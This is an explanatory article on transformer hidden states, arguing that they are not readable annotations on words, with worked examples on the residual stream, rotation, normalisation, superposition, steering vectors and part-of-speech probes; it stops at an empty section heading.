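# Hidden states in transformers: why they are not readable annotations on words

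## Word vectors, hidden states and the annotation analogy

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a transformer computes for each word of a text between input and output. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, which are programs that calculate the words likely to come next in a text. Each word has one hidden state at each stage of the calculation. The first is the model's fixed entry for that word, and later ones also include information from the surrounding text.

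Popular explanations often describe this process as note-taking. The model writes "(verb)" next to "cash" and "(financial institution)" next to "bank", and the notes get longer from one stage to the next. The best-known example is *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, by a journalist and a cognitive scientist (Lee and Trott, 2023), which offers this annotation analogy as a teaching device. To judge how accurate the analogy is, readers need to know something about the parts of a real transformer.

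### Tokens and word vectors

Software first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or parts of words. GPT-3, released in 2020, remains a convenient example because OpenAI published its dimensions but not those of GPT-4. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model contains a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and its first step is to look up the row for each token in the text. That row is the word vector, also called an embedding. Its numbers start as essentially random values, and training, rather than a person, adjusts them along with all the model's other numbers to make the model better at predicting the next token of ordinary text.

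The distances and directions between word vectors can reflect relationships between words. Lee and Trott illustrate this with word2vec, a 2013 Google project that represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The vectors closest to the one for "cat" belong to "dog", "kitten" and "pet". Subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding the one for "small" gives a vector whose nearest word is "smallest". A grammatical relationship can therefore correspond to a roughly constant difference between vectors, which matters when a model adds vectors together.

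A word vector does not depend on context. "Cash" has the same one in "cash the cheque" and "pay in cash", although it is a verb in the first phrase and a noun in the second. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) uses this limitation as a control. The study matches brain recordings of people reading a story against numbers from Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. The model's word vectors ("layer 0") are a target with no information about the story so far, and its hidden states after layer 20 are a target with a lot of it.

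### Attention and feed-forward steps

The layers lie between those two points. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, of the same length. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. GPT-1, from 2018, had 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. Every layer has the same two steps, attention and feed-forward, but uses its own learned numbers to carry them out.

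Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, set it out as follows. From the vector at each position, the model computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. To update position *i*, the model compares the query at *i* with the key at every available position *j* by taking their dot product: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. It scales these scores down and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1, using a function called softmax. The result is the weighted sum of the values:

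weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query_i · key_j / √d)

output_i = sum over j of weight(i, j) × value_j

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A final learned matrix maps the output back to the full length of the hidden state. In "John wants his bank to cash the", a high weight from "his" to "John" would bring information from John's position to the position of "his". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and adds their outputs. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, or 9,216 in all.

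The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get a longer list (49,152 numbers in GPT-3), passes each number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Across all layers, these matrices hold almost two-thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion learned numbers. Because the step uses only one position's vector, any context it responds to must have reached that vector through attention. Lee and Trott give an example from researchers at Tel Aviv University, who found a unit in a 16-layer model that responded to text about television, including a passage ending "the original NBC daytime version, archived". The feed-forward step had only the vector for "archived" as input there, so earlier attention steps had presumably added information from the earlier words.

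### The additive rule

Neither step replaces the vector it works on. The model adds the output of each step to what was already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + update

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as two additions per layer, one for attention and one for the feed-forward step. With invented vectors of three numbers instead of 12,288, a layer might do this to "cash":

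| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Hidden state before the layer | 0.2, −1.0, 0.5 |
| Attention update | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 |
| Feed-forward update | −0.1, 0.6, 0.0 |
| Hidden state after the layer | 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 |

Because every layer follows this rule, each hidden state is a running total of the word vector and all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every step takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so earlier layers affect later ones through the stream. The 2017 transformer rescaled the total after each addition, whereas modern models rescale only the copy that goes into each step and leave the total as a plain sum.

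After the last layer, a final learned matrix called the unembedding turns a hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from these. To continue a text, the model has to unembed only the hidden state at the last position. Because the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split each score into a part from the word vector and a part from each update, leaving aside a final rescaling.

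Some large models from 2026 modify the plain sum of word vector and updates. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that adding every update at full strength makes hidden states grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. It replaces the fixed weights with learned ones that depend on the input. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model released in July 2026, uses this method, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead carries several parallel streams at each position and mixes them from layer to layer. In both designs a hidden state is still a mixture of the word vector and later updates, but their contributions are harder to separate. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most methods for studying a model's internals assume a single stream. These methods do not carry over directly to designs with several. The models that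 researchers have examined most closely, such as GPT-2 and BERT, use one stream and plain addition.

### Context from the left, or from both sides

Which positions are available to attention depends on the type of model. In GPT-type models, also called decoder-only or causal models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the weights for all later positions to zero. This suits a system that produces text one token at a time, since the later tokens do not exist yet. In BERT-type models, or encoders, every position can draw on the whole input. *BERT* (2018) introduced a training task that fits this design, in which the model uses the text on both sides to fill in words that the researchers have masked. Such models do not generate text, and since ChatGPT the term "large language model" has mostly meant the GPT type, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes.

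This difference matters in studies of ambiguous words. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, started with a set of English sentences in which a neighbouring word settles the ambiguous word's meaning. The clue comes before the nouns ("marinated lamb") and after the verbs ("broke the promise"). They dropped the verbs from their main analysis because they were using Pythia, a family of GPT-type models, and such a model computes its hidden states for "broke" without any information from "the promise".

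### The diagram and its caveats

Lee and Trott's diagram shows the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" entering a two-layer model. (They call each layer a "transformer", a word technical writers usually reserve for the whole network.) The first layer identifies "wants" and "cash", which can also be nouns, as verbs, which the diagram marks with "(verb)" in red beside each word. The second layer adds that "bank" means a financial institution and that "his" refers to John. Each row of words includes the notes from the row below, plus the new ones.

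They then suggest that GPT-3's vectors are long enough to think of the extra dimensions as "scratch space" in which the model writes notes to itself that later layers can read and revise. In their example of a 1,000-word story, the 60th of 96 layers might have a vector for John with a long parenthesis attached, describing him as the main character, male, married to Cheryl, a cousin of Donald, from Minnesota, currently in Boise, and looking for a lost wallet.

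Lee and Trott say that a real model would store the information in the red labels by modifying the word vectors "in ways that are difficult for humans to interpret", rather than as text. Interpretation is difficult because a property like "verb" need not have a number of its own. They call the two-layer model "purely hypothetical" and tell readers not to take its details too seriously. That warning is sensible, since a GPT-type model could not use "his bank" to classify "wants". They also allow that some of the facts about John might be in the vectors for Cheryl, Boise or the wallet instead. A close reader will form few false beliefs, but the diagram is easier to remember than these caveats.

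The annotation analogy also correctly conveys that context accumulates from layer to layer. Lee and Trott's article describes an experiment in which Brown University researchers gave a 24-layer version of GPT-2 a question about the capital of Poland and checked its top prediction for the next word after each layer. For the first 15 layers, the prediction looked random. It was "Poland" from layer 16 to layer 19 and "Warsaw" from layer 20 on. A feed-forward update caused the change at layer 20, and when the researchers added the same vector to "China", they got "Beijing".

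Rivière and Trott looked for the attention heads behind this kind of build-up. In the smallest Pythia model, one head in layer 3 gave an average attention weight of 0.76 out of 1 to the word that signals the ambiguous noun's meaning. Disabling the heads they identified made the model worse at separating the noun's meanings. The heads in that model were rather brittle, and many were sensitive to the clue word's position and part of speech. A larger Pythia model had heads that were more robust to such changes.

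Context builds up in a word's hidden state less neatly than the image of a growing parenthesis suggests. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of ambiguous words in three models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B. The states for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the models' next-token predictions for the two senses differed most in the final layers. So the effect of context on the output kept growing while one common measure of its presence in the hidden states declined.

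### Five assumptions

A reader who keeps the diagram and forgets the caveats is likely to assume five things about how a model stores context.

1. The note is separate from the word. On the page, "cash" and "(verb)" are two pieces of text, and an editor could delete the second without touching the first.
2. The note uses human categories. "Verb" is a term from school grammar, and the diagram implies that the model sorts words into the same classes as a grammarian, with the same boundaries.
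3. The note sits beside the word it describes, and the word itself stays as it was. To find out what the model has registered about "cash", one would look at the position of "cash", and the original word would still be there at every layer.
4. What is written is what the model uses. If "(verb)" appears at layer 1, later layers consult it, and changing it to "(noun)" would change the prediction accordingly.
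5. The note could be translated into English without loss. The parenthesis about John is already in English, as if the 12,288 numbers were a code for a sentence that someone with the key could write out in full.

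## How context is added to a word's vector

A transformer has only one list of numbers at the position of "cash". An update changes the same numbers that represent the word, so it is not separate from the word the way a written note would be.

### A worked example

Suppose the word vector for "cash" is (3, 1) and the model represents the property "verb" by the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Both are invented. The direction has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In "John wants his bank to cash the", a layer uses the word "to" as evidence that "cash" is a verb here, and adds 2v:

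(3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)

Both numbers have changed, and neither of them is the note. To find how far the vector extends along v, take the dot product:

before: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

after: 4.2 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4.6

The reading has gone up by 2, the amount of v that the layer added. It did not start at zero, because the vector for "cash" already leaned towards "verb" before the layer added any context. The annotation analogy leaves this out, since words in the diagram enter the first layer with no annotations. Real word vectors probably carry a good deal of grammar from the start. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) study how Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They think it very likely that the word vector for "man" already includes "singular", because "man"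 is a singular noun in most sentences. The number of a word like "deer" is only settled by context, as in "one deer".

A second word, with the vector (3.6, 1.8), leans further towards "verb" than "cash" does, so a smaller update brings it to the same place.

| | Word vector | Reading along v | Update | Hidden state | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cash" | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 2v | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
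| Second word | (3.6, 1.8) | 3.6 | 1v | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |

The next layer receives (4.2, 2.6) in both cases, so it processes them the same way. More generally, any word vector *w* can lead to any hidden state *h* if the updates add up to *h* − *w*, so the hidden state alone does not determine which word vector and updates produced it.

A researcher who runs the model has more information than the next layer receives. They know which token went in and can save each update before the model adds it. Solinsky and Pakhomov save the updates and analyse them one at a time, because they find the running total a mixture that is harder to interpret.

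With 512 numbers per vector, as in Pythia-70m, two different words are very unlikely to end up with exactly the same hidden state. Updates can also point in nearly perpendicular directions, so adding one hardly changes the reading along another. Solinsky and Pakhomov expect the stream to lose little information in such cases. A later layer may therefore still be able to read both the word's identity and its part of speech, but it has no general way to separate the part of the "verb" reading that came with the word from the part that came from the context.

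### Turning the axes

The example might suggest that "verb" is at least partly located in the second number, since v has its larger entry there. Turn the whole plane by 90 degrees, which sends every vector (x, y) to (−y, x). The hidden state becomes (−2.6, 4.2) and the verb direction becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The reading is

−2.6 × −0.8 + 4.2 × 0.6 = 4.6

as before. The first number has gone from 4.2 to −2.6, and the first entry of the verb direction has changed sign, yet the vector extends exactly as far towards "verb". What stays fixed is the relationship between the hidden state and the direction. Looking for the one number that means "verb" is like asking which map coordinate means "uphill".

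In a real model this works only if everything connected to the residual stream turns together. Write R for the rotation and Rᵀ for the opposite rotation. A matrix that writes into the stream then needs R applied to its output, and a matrix that reads from the stream needs Rᵀ applied to its input:

reading matrix × hidden state = (reading matrix × Rᵀ) × (R × hidden state)

The two rotations cancel, so the step receives the same numbers as before. But rotating only one layer would break the model. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that the same rotation must apply to the word vectors, all the layers and the final output matrix, because they all share one running sum.

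Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, took a language model with 200 million learned numbers and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Such rotations made the predictions slightly worse on average, but by far less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting values.

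Separate training runs seem to settle on different axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that had the same design but different random starting values. From the third layer on, a dictionary of directions fitted to one copy's hidden states reconstructed those of the other copies worse than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation, fitted separately for each pair of models, the same dictionary accounted for 85 to 99% of the variation. The fitted rotations looked like random ones, so the 17th number in one copy's hidden states has no particular connection with the 17th number in another's.

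Rotation explains a large part of the mismatch between the two copies, but not all of it, so McCann's conclusion that they compute the same thing in rotated coordinates goes further than the evidence. In a smaller model from the same study, a dictionary also reconstructed random noise well when the noise had the same average and spread as real hidden states, so good reconstruction is a weak test. A stricter test is whether each dictionary entry becomes active on the same tokens in both copies. On that test, the correlation was close to zero before the rotation and about 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

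### Normalisation and other limits

Some parts of a transformer single out particular axes. The clearest case is inside the feed-forward step, where the model applies a non-linear function to each entry of a longer list. One such function, called a rectifier or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 90 degrees, it becomes (1, 1), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes matter here. Researchers call the entries of this longer list neurons, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. The model does not apply such a function to each entry of a hidden state.

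Even so, a few coordinates of the hidden state are unusually large in practice. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 of them among the 1,280 in a typical layer of their model. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many coordinates. Versions of the model trained with random rotations built into every layer performed just as well, so the model did not need these axes. The researchers suspect the cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each learned number, but they did not prove it.

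Normalisation, the rescaling of the copy that goes into each step, can also depend on the axes. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = α × x / √(mean of the squared entries)

Here α is a learned number. Rotation changes the vector's entries but not its length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which uses rotated hidden states to hide users' text from a server, includes a proof. Many models use a separate α for each coordinate, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out. McCann avoided this by multiplying those factors into the neighbouring matrices.

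An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling. For (4.2, 2.6), the average is 3.4, so subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.8), which rescales to (1, −1). The rotated version, (−2.6, 4.2), becomes (−1, 1). The readings along the matching verb directions are now −0.2 and 1.4, so the two versions no longer agree. This two-entry example greatly exaggerates the effect, because in a vector with thousands of entries, subtracting the average removes only one direction out of thousands. Elhage and colleagues also found that unusually large entries appeared even without this subtraction.

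Normalisation can also cause an unrelated update to weaken an earlier one, and this effect matters more for the annotation analogy. The direction u = (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to v. Suppose a later layer adds 10u to the hidden state for a reason unrelated to part of speech.

| | Hidden state | Reading along v | Reading after RMSNorm (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the verb update | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.32 |
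| After the unrelated update | (12.2, −3.4) | 4.6 | 0.51 |

The verb reading in the stream is still 4.6, but the next step uses the rescaled copy, where that reading has shrunk to well under half its former size. Written notes are different, because adding a new one doesn't make the existing ones fainter.

For the same reason, the size of an update means little by itself. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) studies steering, the technique of adding vectors to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The typical length of a hidden state varies across layers and models, so the paper reports each added vector's length as a fraction of that typical length.

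### Superposition

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and the space of vectors with 12,288 numbers has room for only 12,288. A language model may well need to represent more features than that, counting every person, place, topic and grammatical property that could matter for the next word. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by letting directions overlap, so that they are not all at right angles.

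The smallest interesting case has three features and two numbers. Call the features "verb", "money" and "quotation", and give them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

verb = (1, 0)

money = (−0.5, 0.87)

quotation = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only "verb" is active, at strength 1, the hidden state is (1, 0). Reading along the verb direction correctly gives 1, but reading along either of the others gives −0.5 even though neither feature is present. This unwanted reading is called interference. Rearranging the directions would not help, because no three directions of length 1 in a plane have a smaller total of squared dot products between them.

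Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this arrangement to show what a rectifier can and cannot correct. They assume that features are either absent or positive. The cases where only two features are active follow from the same arithmetic.

| Active features | Readings (verb, money, quotation) | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| verb 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
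| verb 1, money 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| verb 1, money 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the rectifier removes the interference, whatever the feature's strength. With two equally strong features, it leaves the right pair active but at half their values. If one of the two is much weaker, the rectifier sets it to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart.

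A rectifier alone does not remove positive interference. Five directions spaced evenly around the plane are 72 degrees apart, and each picks up 0.31 from an active neighbour. The model can subtract 0.31 from every reading before the rectifier, which removes the false signal but also cuts the true one from 1 to 0.69. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small trained networks do roughly this and make the vectors slightly longer to compensate.

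The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. When most features were active most of the time, a network with 20 features and five numbers kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features active less often, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, which networks without a rectifier never did.

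A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why rarity matters. A single number can store two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. Rectifiers can read both correctly unless both are active, when they cancel and both readings are wrong. If each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, sharing the number produces errors in 0.01% of inputs, compared with 1% when the number stores one feature and ignores the other. Sharing is the better choice for any frequency below one half.

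Overlaps can be much smaller when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. The errors still add up, and with 100 other features active at full strength, a reading would typically be off by about 0.09. Real features, however, do not point in random directions or occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can place features that often occur together in similar directions, so that the interference between them makes each one easier to restore.

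Elhage and colleagues warned that it is "very unclear" what carries over from such small networks to real ones. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) provide evidence from a language model in *Superposition Without Interference?*, using Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of directions meant to undo superposition, after layer 13 and retrained the model around it. They then replaced the direction for one first name with that for another while the model solved arithmetic problems. The new name appeared correctly in 62% of the answers. When they retrained with a penalty that pushed the dictionary's directions closer to right angles, this rose to 75%, and the model's arithmetic did not get worse. Overlap therefore seems to cause some of the failures, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because a quarter of the swaps still failed with the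 strongest penalty.

Superposition is easy to confuse with a change of axes, because in both cases a single number responds to several unrelated features. Suppose "verb" lies along (0.71, 0.71) and "money" along (−0.71, 0.71). Both entries of the hidden state respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so reading along one picks up nothing from the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own entry. No rotation can do that for the three directions at 120 degrees, because rotation preserves angles and the dot products stay at −0.5.

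Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute mixed responses to a change of axes. They mention a neuron in an image classifier that was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars, and show how a system could store "noun", "singular" and "animal" either in three separate numbers or in mixtures of the three. This is a possible explanation, but superposition would also produce mixed responses, and we can't tell which is responsible from a list of the things a neuron responds to. Their word example stretches the vectors as well as turning them, so it works only in a network without normalisation.

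### Why addition does not make the network linear

Every update to a hidden state is an addition, but John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this does not imply the effects are additive too. On his account, adding twice as much "verb" to a hidden state need not make the model act as if it had received twice as much evidence.

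Hewitt accepts that a hidden state is a plain sum of earlier contributions. The trouble starts when someone changes one of them. Add a vector v after layer 10, and the hidden state after layer 20 will usually not be the old one plus v, because layers 11 to 20 have all computed their updates from altered input. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the result as

final hidden state = hidden state at the chosen layer + s × v + R(s)

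where *s* is the amount added and R(s) is the sum of all later updates. The first two terms behave as the simple picture predicts. The third depends on *s* in a way that only running the model will reveal. Hewitt gives three reasons for this: the non-linear function in the feed-forward step, normalisation, and attention, which also brings in information from other positions. The first two matter most.

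Suppose that, in the two-number example, a later feed-forward step contains a neuron that subtracts 4 from the verb reading and then applies a rectifier. For "cash", which starts at 2.6, an update of 1v leaves the neuron at zero. An update of 2v gives 0.6 and 4v gives 2.6, so doubling the update more than quadruples the response. For the second word, which starts at 3.6, the same 2v gives 1.6. The effect of an update therefore depends on the word it is added to, which is another way it is less separate from the word than a note would be.

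Hewitt adds that a network without any running sum is "linear" in the same empty sense, because its state at each layer is the latest contribution times one plus all the earlier ones times zero. The residual stream therefore does not justify a method that relies on adding vectors. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) still offers this kind of justification. It adds emotion vectors to hidden states and describes this as "architecturally compatible" with the stream, since later layers process the addition like any other activation. That is true of the later layers, but it does not establish how the addition will affect their computations.

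Adding vectors often works, which is the best reply to Hewitt. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed "plural" directions from the updates at plural nouns, and Pythia-70m switched to singular verbs. Hewitt accepts such results and suggests they may occur because the running sum makes it easier for training to find functions that respond to additions in an orderly way. On this view, researchers have to establish empirically, case by case, that such methods work.

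*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) added varying amounts of a vector at layer 16 and measured how far the model's active features were from those on a set of reference texts. At four later layers, up to layer 31, this distance changed smoothly with the amount added, following a roughly parabolic curve rather than changing in proportion. The best amount was similar at every layer.

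*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether an addition stays separate. The experimenters added a vector that changed how a Qwen or Llama model handled a word task, then subtracted the same vector at a later layer, leaving in place any changes the layers in between had made. If those layers had turned the addition into something else, the effect should have survived the subtraction. The effect vanished in all 14 cases unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. So for much of the network, the addition could still be removed, rather like a note. The experimenters could do this because they had chosen the vector and knew exactly what to subtract.

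Other results are less encouraging. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that some concepts were present in the hidden states of Gemma and OLMo models at earlier layers, but adding a vector for them there had no effect. Adding the vector worked only at late layers, once the concept lined up with the directions that the final output matrix uses. In a forum post from August 2026, Guda describes rotating, once and at an early layer, the few directions in which hidden states differed most from prompt to prompt. The rotation turned this part of the hidden state by more than 90 degrees, but in most of the models the following layers had returned it to within about one degree of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer.

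## Finding part of speech with probes

The worked examples used an invented "verb" direction. To look for one in a real model, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a label such as part of speech. Much of the evidence that hidden states contain grammatical information comes from probes. But a high score is hard to interpret because it can reflect what the model has computed, what the probe has memorised, or how easy the test words are.

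### How a linear probe works

The researcher starts with sentences in which people have marked each word's part of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "base form of a verb". The researcher runs the sentences through the model, saves the hidden state at each word from one layer, and pairs it with the word's tag. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) points out that the hidden states could otherwise change to suit the probe.

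A linear probe has one row of numbers and one offset for each tag:

score for a tag = (row for that tag · hidden state) + offset

Each row is a direction, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the row for "verb" is (0.6, 0.8), the row for "noun" is (0.8, −0.6), and both offsets are zero. For the earlier example of "cash", the probe gives these results:

| | Vector | Verb score | Noun score | Probability of "verb" |
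|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| After the verb update | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.94 |

Training adjusts the rows and offsets to make the correct tags more probable. The probe's accuracy is the share of words in new sentences whose correct tag gets the highest score.

The probe receives only one word's vector, not the sentence. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) give the example "The Met is closing soon", where "Met" is a museum and not the past tense of "meet". If a probe correctly labels "Met" as a noun, information from "The" or "is" has presumably reached that word's hidden state. But this reasoning only applies to words that can't be labeled without context, and most can. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at BERT's layer 0, before the model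 had added any context.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe that correctly tagged 97.2% of words from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that was not a transformer. When they replaced ELMo's context layers with an untrained network, the probe still tagged 96.3% correctly. The untrained network had learned nothing about how context affects grammar, so the probe must have relied mostly on the words themselves. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

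Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve in this way. They give each word form a random tag and keep that tag in every sentence. "Cash" might always be a "preposition" and "bank" always a "number". The random tags occur about as often as the real ones but have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then define

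selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags, which gives a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a non-linear middle layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its success on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could learn almost any labelling of the words. When Hewitt and Liang limited the linear probe to 10 dimensions, its selectivity rose to 33.0 points and its accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.2 points.

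Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 2 are slightly less accurate than probes on layer 1 and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but they have the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so the probe has to rely more on grammatical information that ELMo has computed.

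The table also shows a weakness of selectivity as a measure. Accuracy on the random tags varies by more than 10 points, while accuracy on the real tags varies by less than one. Selectivity can therefore rise because memorising has become harder, even if part of speech is no easier to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline and takes a high value to mean that the hidden state "genuinely encodes" the property. That interpretation is too strong, particularly for comparisons between layers.

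Other researchers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The control task therefore tests whether a probe can memorise words, not whether it could learn labels that depend on context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to a false assumption behind control tasks, that hidden states contain no information about the random tags. Each tag depends only on the word, and the word can usually be recovered from the hidden state, so the hidden state does contain information about the tag.

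*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, which combines a probe's errors with its complexity. A complex probe then scores worse than a simple one with the same accuracy.

### Where the categories come from

The researcher chooses the labels a probe can assign. Hewitt and Liang's probe sorted words into 45 classes because the Penn Treebank has 45 tags, whereas the probes in *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) used only nouns, verbs and adjectives. If a model groups words in a way that grammarians have no name for, a part-of-speech probe will not reveal that grouping, because the probe always assigns one of the labels it was given.

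The control task is the clearest evidence that a probe can recover categories the model doesn't itself represent. Hewitt and Liang invented their random tags after ELMo was trained, yet a linear probe recovered 71% of them by using word identity. The probe recovers real part-of-speech tags more accurately than random ones, so the hidden states do contain something related to grammar. But the probe may still be constructing "verb" from several pieces of information that the model never combines in that way.

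Hewitt and Liang's non-linear probes often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, but the treebank labels it singular because it is part of a company's name. Their linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the non-linear probes detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them into a category that the hidden state did not contain.

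Readability and usefulness also don't always improve by similar amounts. *Every Part Has Its Role* reports an experiment in which copies of a language model received extra training focused on nouns, verbs or adjectives. The focus on verbs improved results most consistently across seven tasks, but it did not make a probe correspondingly better at telling the word classes apart.

### Words that need context

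The endings of words like "happiness" and "quickly" almost determine their part of speech, so a correct label is weak evidence that the hidden state encodes context. "Cash" is a better test because it can be a noun or a verb. Ray Choudhury and Kalra checked how many such words three common part-of-speech datasets contain, and found that looking up each word in the training data was enough to label about 90%, 97% and 98% of the test items. They removed those items and tested linear probes on the rest, using the top layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model.

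| | All test items | Hard items only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa, trained | 94–98% | 80–84% |
| The same models with random weights | 61–66% | 17–26% |

The trained models lost some accuracy on the hard items, and the untrained ones lost most of theirs. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary probes can distinguish the two if the test data is difficult enough, and that more elaborate measures such as description length may therefore be unnecessary.

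This is better evidence than accuracy on all words, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context. The hard items include words with several possible tags and words that never appeared in the probe's training data. An unfamiliar word may still have a familiar ending that hints at its tag. The random models also had random word vectors, so part of the gap must come from information the trained word vectors contain before the model adds context.

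In GPT-type models, the hidden state at each word depends only on that word and the words before it. "Cash" therefore has exactly the same hidden state at every layer in "Cash the cheque" and "Cash is scarce", so no probe at that position can label both correctly. The model can work out whether "Cash" is a verb or a noun only at later positions, which counts against the idea that a hidden state is an annotation on its own word.

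*Trick or Neat* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this limitation, although its probes predicted whether a sentence was ambiguous, not a word's part of speech. At layer 6, probes at the sentence's last noun were 83% accurate in Llama-3 and 93% accurate in Gemma, and they improved in later layers. At the first noun and first verb, accuracy reached only 60 to 69% and levelled off from the middle layers onward. The paper suggests that the last noun has a special role, but a simpler explanation is that the hidden state there can draw on nearly the whole sentence.

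### Borderline classes

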